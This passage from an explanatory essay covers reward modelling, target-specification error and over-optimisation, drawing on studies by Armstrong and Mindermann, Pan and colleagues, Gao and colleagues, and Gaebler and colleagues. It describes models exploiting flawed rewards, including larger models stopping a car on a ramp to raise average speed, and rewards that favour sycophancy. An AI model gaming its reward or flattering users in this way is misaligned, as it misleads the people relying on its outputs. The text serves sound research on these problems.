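where r_i and r_j are the two scores. A response that scores one point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being the preferred one, and a two-point lead makes it 88%.

Developers can raise the score in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that high-scoring responses become more common. Both methods move the responses away from what the original model would have written. Researchers measure this distance by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge.

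Capability error can arise here if the reward model predicts people's choices badly or the language model fails to produce high-scoring responses. Target-specification error is the gap between the recorded choices and what users want.

### Decisions made for another purpose

When developers commission comparisons, they choose the cases, write the question and pick the people who answer it. They have none of this control over an institution's past decisions, such as which posts a platform's moderators removed, which applicants a university admitted or which claims a benefits office refused.

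If moderators review only the posts that users report, the record contains no decision about the rest. A developer who treats every unreported post as acceptable will mislabel any unacceptable posts that nobody reported. Records of past decisions can also reflect limits unrelated to merit. A programme with 100 places rejects the applicant it ranks 101st, but would have accepted the same person if it had 120 places. A benefits office may refuse one claim because the claimant does not qualify and another because a form arrived late, and record both as refusals.

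A reward model that predicted all these decisions perfectly would give lower scores to claimants who struggle with forms. It could also reproduce or reverse any prejudice among the officials, depending on which outcome it learns from, as with police searches.

Some of the data developers use for language models fall between commissioned judgements and institutional records. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. Nobody had asked the voters to compare the two. A story posted at a busy hour may collect more votes whatever its quality. The dataset's creators had filtered the pairs by posting time, length and engagement, but such filters can remove only the influences that someone has thought of and recorded.

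### What an agency's behaviour does not reveal

If officials make mistakes, a developer might try to learn the goal behind their decisions instead of copying the decisions. A system that recovered the goal could then pursue it better than the officials do. Estimating a goal from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal the goal.

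Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward R, which represents its goals, and a *planner* p, which turns goals into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the agent's behaviour, π = p(R). The observer sees only π. To isolate the problem, they assume that the observer knows π perfectly and can predict everything the agent will do, so there is no capability error.

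Take a police force that searches 80 people a day in district A and 20 in district B, although 5% of people in A carry contraband and 10% of those in B do. At least four explanations fit:

| What the force wants | How it chooses searches |
|---|---|
| To find contraband | It wrongly believes that A has more |
| To watch A more closely than B | It does so competently |
| Nothing in particular | It follows habit, and would do so whatever it wanted |
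| To leave contraband unfound | It wrongly believes that A has more, and always does what it thinks will serve its goal worst |

All four explanations predict the same searches, but a system that took over the work would act differently under each. The force now finds about six people a day with contraband. Under the first explanation, the system should move every search to B, where it would find ten a day. Under the second, it should keep watching A closely. The third gives it no goal. Under the fourth, it should move every search to A, where it would find five a day.

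Every possible goal is compatible with the observed behaviour, because any R can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever its goal, as in the third row. An observer who cannot rule out any goal cannot rule out serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever a system does without knowing the goal, some possible goal makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

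Second, more observation does not help, since the observer already knows π. Watching the force under many different conditions could settle much of the ambiguity about its goals if it made no mistakes, but when the observer does not know what mistakes the force makes, each new observation still fits every goal.

The third step concerns the objection that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the searches, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of them. The habit explanation adds almost nothing to that description. The first explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify a goal and a false belief. The fourth differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the goal and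 one on the planner. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the empty habit explanation and barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite. This step is less rigorous than the first, because program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

In practice, researchers avoid the problem by making assumptions about mistakes. A common one is that people choose noisily, picking each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If the force makes 80% of its searches in A, this assumption implies that it values a search there ln 4 (about 1.39) units more than one in B, so the force's mistake is treated as a preference.

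Other methods estimate particular biases, such as short-sightedness, together with the goal. These work if the actual bias is among those they estimate. In the example, random searches would reveal that B has more contraband, but not whether the force wanted to find it.

People recognise each other's mistakes every day and often agree about them, which might seem to count against the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, which they call *normative assumptions*. The theorem does not rule out learning goals if someone supplies these assumptions from outside the behaviour. Institutions may be easier than individuals in this respect, because a statute often states an institution's purposes. But a police force usually has several, such as finding contraband, deterring crime and reassuring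 residents, and its searches do not show how it should weigh them.

### Flawed rewards and more capable systems

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a more capable system does more harm when its reward is wrong. They wrote nine flawed rewards by hand for simulations of traffic, a COVID response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained models of very different sizes on each flawed reward and measured how well each model did on the true reward, which they knew, as in an oracle test.

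In one simulation, the true aim was to shorten commutes, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller models let a car merge onto a motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp. The far more numerous cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commuting time also rose, because the car on the ramp never reached its destination.

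Larger models did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was sudden. They did worse in one of the four cases where the reward included the right aims but gave them the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it measured something else or covered only part of the road network. Nine cases is a small sample, and size is only one kind of capability. With one Atari reward, larger models did no worse, but training for long enough did reduce the true score.

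Pan and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some in which the true reward fell. An agency that checks whether its records roughly track the intended target would therefore learn little about what a strong optimiser would do with them.

Whether the insulin case involves a target-specification error also depends on whose aim one adopts. Larger models reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues took cost as the true reward because some patients cannot afford the safest treatment. For a patient who cares only about safety, there was no such error.

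Gao and colleagues studied capability error in the reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

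The true score, as measured by the large model, first rose and then usually fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come from choosing the best of about 150 responses, and choosing the best of 24 million would be no better than taking the first. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

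The true score can fall under optimisation only if the reward model's errors depend on the kind of response. Random errors would only shrink the gain. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true gain is then a fixed share of the apparent gain, equal to the variance of the true score divided by the variance of the total. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real, however hard one optimises. Gao and colleagues give an example of errors that depend on the response, in which a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better rewards length without limit.

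Because the large model's judgements counted as the truth, the labels contained no target-specification error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. The two 2022 studies are therefore about different errors, although people often cite them together. More labels would improve a reward model that has not learned enough, but they would not fix a reward for average speed when people want short commutes.

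### What the 2026 experiments changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain in true reward can never exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses and p is the share of them that suit a given request. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 11.0, and the largest possible gain by only 12%. Optimising much beyond log(pM) therefore brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

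This confirms the earlier results on capability error and makes them more precise. But the judge again supplied both the labels and the truth. The proof also assumes that nobody used information about the true rewards to choose which pairs to compare. An institution's record would usually violate this assumption, because agencies open cases when they already suspect something.

Raychev and colleagues found evidence that a more accurate reward model is not always a better one to train on. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the Reddit votes, used it to label other pairs, and trained smaller judges on those labels. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges matched the held-out labels better at every size. But when both kinds were used to train language models to write stories, the 32-billion-parameter model rated the writer trained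 with the verdict-only judge better in seven of eight comparisons.

One reasoning judge trained a better writer when it was right on 79.2% of held-out pairs of human stories than a later version did when it was right on 82.3%. These pairs test a judge on the kind of story it learned from, but a language model in training keeps producing new kinds.

In the same experiments, Raychev and colleagues found that, with a reasoning judge, the true score peaked after about 320 training steps for a model with 4 billion parameters and after about 130 for one with 8 billion. Gao and colleagues had earlier compared two sizes of language model and found that the true score peaked at about the same KL divergence for both. The larger model may exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner, but it may also move further in each step, so peaks measured in training steps can't be compared directly with peaks measured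 in KL divergence. With verdict-only judges, larger models did better.

The ranking of the judges is uncertain. When another language model compared the best stories from each side, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated model's stories began with the same line. Readers would notice this repetition, but a judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot detect it. Neither more votes nor a more accurate judge would remove this target-specification error.

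*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward with a wrong target as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable a response is, s is some other feature that the labels reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a language model starts by writing equal numbers of plain replies, which are acceptable 90% of the time, and flattering ones, which are acceptable 60% of the time, so 75% of its replies are acceptable. If s is 0.2 for plain replies and 0.9 for flattering ones, and α is 0.6, plain replies earn a reward of 0.62 and flattering ones earn 0.72.

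Training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. With λ at 0.1, 73% of replies are flattering and only 68% are acceptable. With λ at 0.05, the acceptable share falls to 64%. The reward model in this example has no errors in predicting the labels, so more accurate prediction could not prevent the fall.

### Systematic and random errors in language models

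As language models grow, both the number and the kind of errors they make change. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions many times and divided the models' errors into two parts. The *bias* is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and the *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. Under squared error, the total error is the squared bias plus the variance.

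The random share of models' errors grew as they reasoned or acted for longer. Within one family of models, larger ones made fewer errors overall. The random share fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable systems on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

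The systematic part of a model's error can come from bad learning as well as from a wrong target. For example, suppose a model estimates how many hours of care a claimant needs each week. The claimant needs 14 hours, but officials have awarded 10 in such cases. The model's answers average 11, with a variance of 4. Its average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 when measured against the awards, of which 80% is random, and 9 + 4 = 13 when measured against need, of which only 31% is random.

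In a second office, officials correctly awarded 14 hours, but the model learned from too few cases and also averages 11, with the same variance. Its errors against need are identical to the first model's, but here the fault is in the model rather than the awards. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the answers with the awards as well as with need. Averaging several answers does not help, because it reduces only the variance.

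Hägele and colleagues make the same division in their discussion, splitting bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from the one people intended. They believe none of their tasks had a seriously wrong objective, so their results do not show how large the second part is in practice. They warn that the second part would come to dominate where the objective is poor, because the other errors shrink as models improve.

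Comparing several models does not conclusively show whether an error comes from limited capability or a wrong target. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which examines language models that score transcripts of school lessons, separates errors due to the choice of model or prompt from biases that persist across models. A shared bias might come from a wrong target or from similar training data, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right.

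### Rewards limited to stated criteria

Limiting a model to stated criteria, as Isley and colleagues did for admissions, restricts what it can learn from biased decisions. The models given only the criteria treated male and female versions of an application almost alike, however much bias the researchers added to the scores. With the largest bias, a model trained on ordinary text embeddings would have admitted almost no women.

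Deleting names and pronouns before computing the embeddings did not remove all information about gender. Given one man and one woman, a model using the embeddings could still tell which was which 81% of the time, compared with 62% when it had only the criteria. Adding the embeddings to the criteria made models better at predicting the corrupted scores but worse at predicting the original ones, which is what one would expect from the theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues.

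The original scores could have been biased too, so Isley and colleagues repeated the test with enrolled students' first-year grades. They corrupted the grades in the same way, and the models limited to the criteria again chose students with higher true grades.

The method failed when the bias favoured one of the listed criteria. In another test, the researchers gave a bonus to applicants with degrees in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and penalised everyone else. The models limited to the criteria still treated male and female versions of an application alike, and still chose more women than the embedding models did. But the classes they selected got worse as the bonus grew, and were eventually worse than the embedding models' selections. Degree subject was one of the criteria, so the models could learn the bonus directly. The researchers had also exempted these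 subjects from the usual penalty on large weights, which may have made the failure more severe.

An enforcement agency could easily run into this problem. Any list of criteria for predicting crime would probably include past arrests, which uneven patrols skew.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, applied the idea to rewards for language models. They used an AI model to turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act. Their reward is a weighted sum of a response's scores on 89 of these criteria.

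To test the criteria-based reward, researchers changed a growing share of job-recommendation comparisons to favour gender stereotypes. As this share rose, language models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped advice, even when recommending films, which had played no part in the training. With the criteria-based reward, the share of stereotyped advice hardly changed. One criterion measures whether a response treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so weighting it can discourage unequal treatment but cannot favour the stereotype.

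This test used fairly weak optimisation. The reward served only to pick the highest-scoring response from a fixed set, and the language model then learned to imitate the chosen responses. Stronger optimisation might find behaviour that the criteria leave out, as the larger models did with the car on the ramp.

### New judgements and written principles

A learned reward most resembles enforcement data when its labels are official decisions and the system's outputs affect later decisions. Suppose a platform trains a system on its moderators' removals, and the moderators then review mainly the posts that the system flags. New labels will come mainly from those posts, much as new balls enter the urn only from the area the officer visited. A university that admits students by a learned score will later have grades only for those it admitted.

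The resemblance is weaker when developers can ask for new judgements. Police can't find out afterwards whether a person they never searched was carrying contraband, but a developer can ask people to compare two new responses at any time. The developer can also pick the pairs at random, ask several people about each and give them longer to decide.

Gao and colleagues predict that, in reinforcement learning, collecting new labels and retraining the reward model k times along the way raises the final true score by βd log(k). They derive this from their formula rather than from an experiment, and they assume that each round works as well as the last. New labels help because they cover the new kinds of response that the language model has begun to produce.

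New labels do not correct mistakes that the labellers share. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. People also tend to prefer responses that agree with their views. An institution that asked the same officials to decide new cases under the same rules would have a similar problem, although it could choose those cases at random.

Developers can also write down what they want, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it revised in October 2026. Such documents state goals directly, so they can supply some of the assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, cannot be inferred from behaviour.

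Someone still has to turn the principles into scores, and target-specification error can return at that stage. Gaebler and colleagues asked three language models to rank responses according to Claude's constitution, which discourages *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. They then fitted weights to each model's rankings. The weight on sycophancy was negative for only one model. It was close to zero for another and positive for the third, which means that the third model's rankings rewarded sycophancy.

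Written principles also leave open how to balance one aim against another. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on fulfilling requests, the language models became more helpful but also more willing to assist with harmful requests. Under the constitution, models should be helpful and avoid harm, but it does not specify exactly how much of one to give up for the other.

Each weight belonged to a named behaviour, so the researchers could see that one contradicted the constitution. After they replaced it with a penalty, the trained models changed their ratings of a poem or an argument much less when the user claimed to like or dislike it. The researchers also tried requiring every weight to have the sign the principles imply. Neither check would catch a weight that has the right sign but is too large, as the weight on an economics degree might be. To find that error, a university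 would need evidence from outside its own past decisions, such as the grades of students it had admitted without regard to their degree subject.
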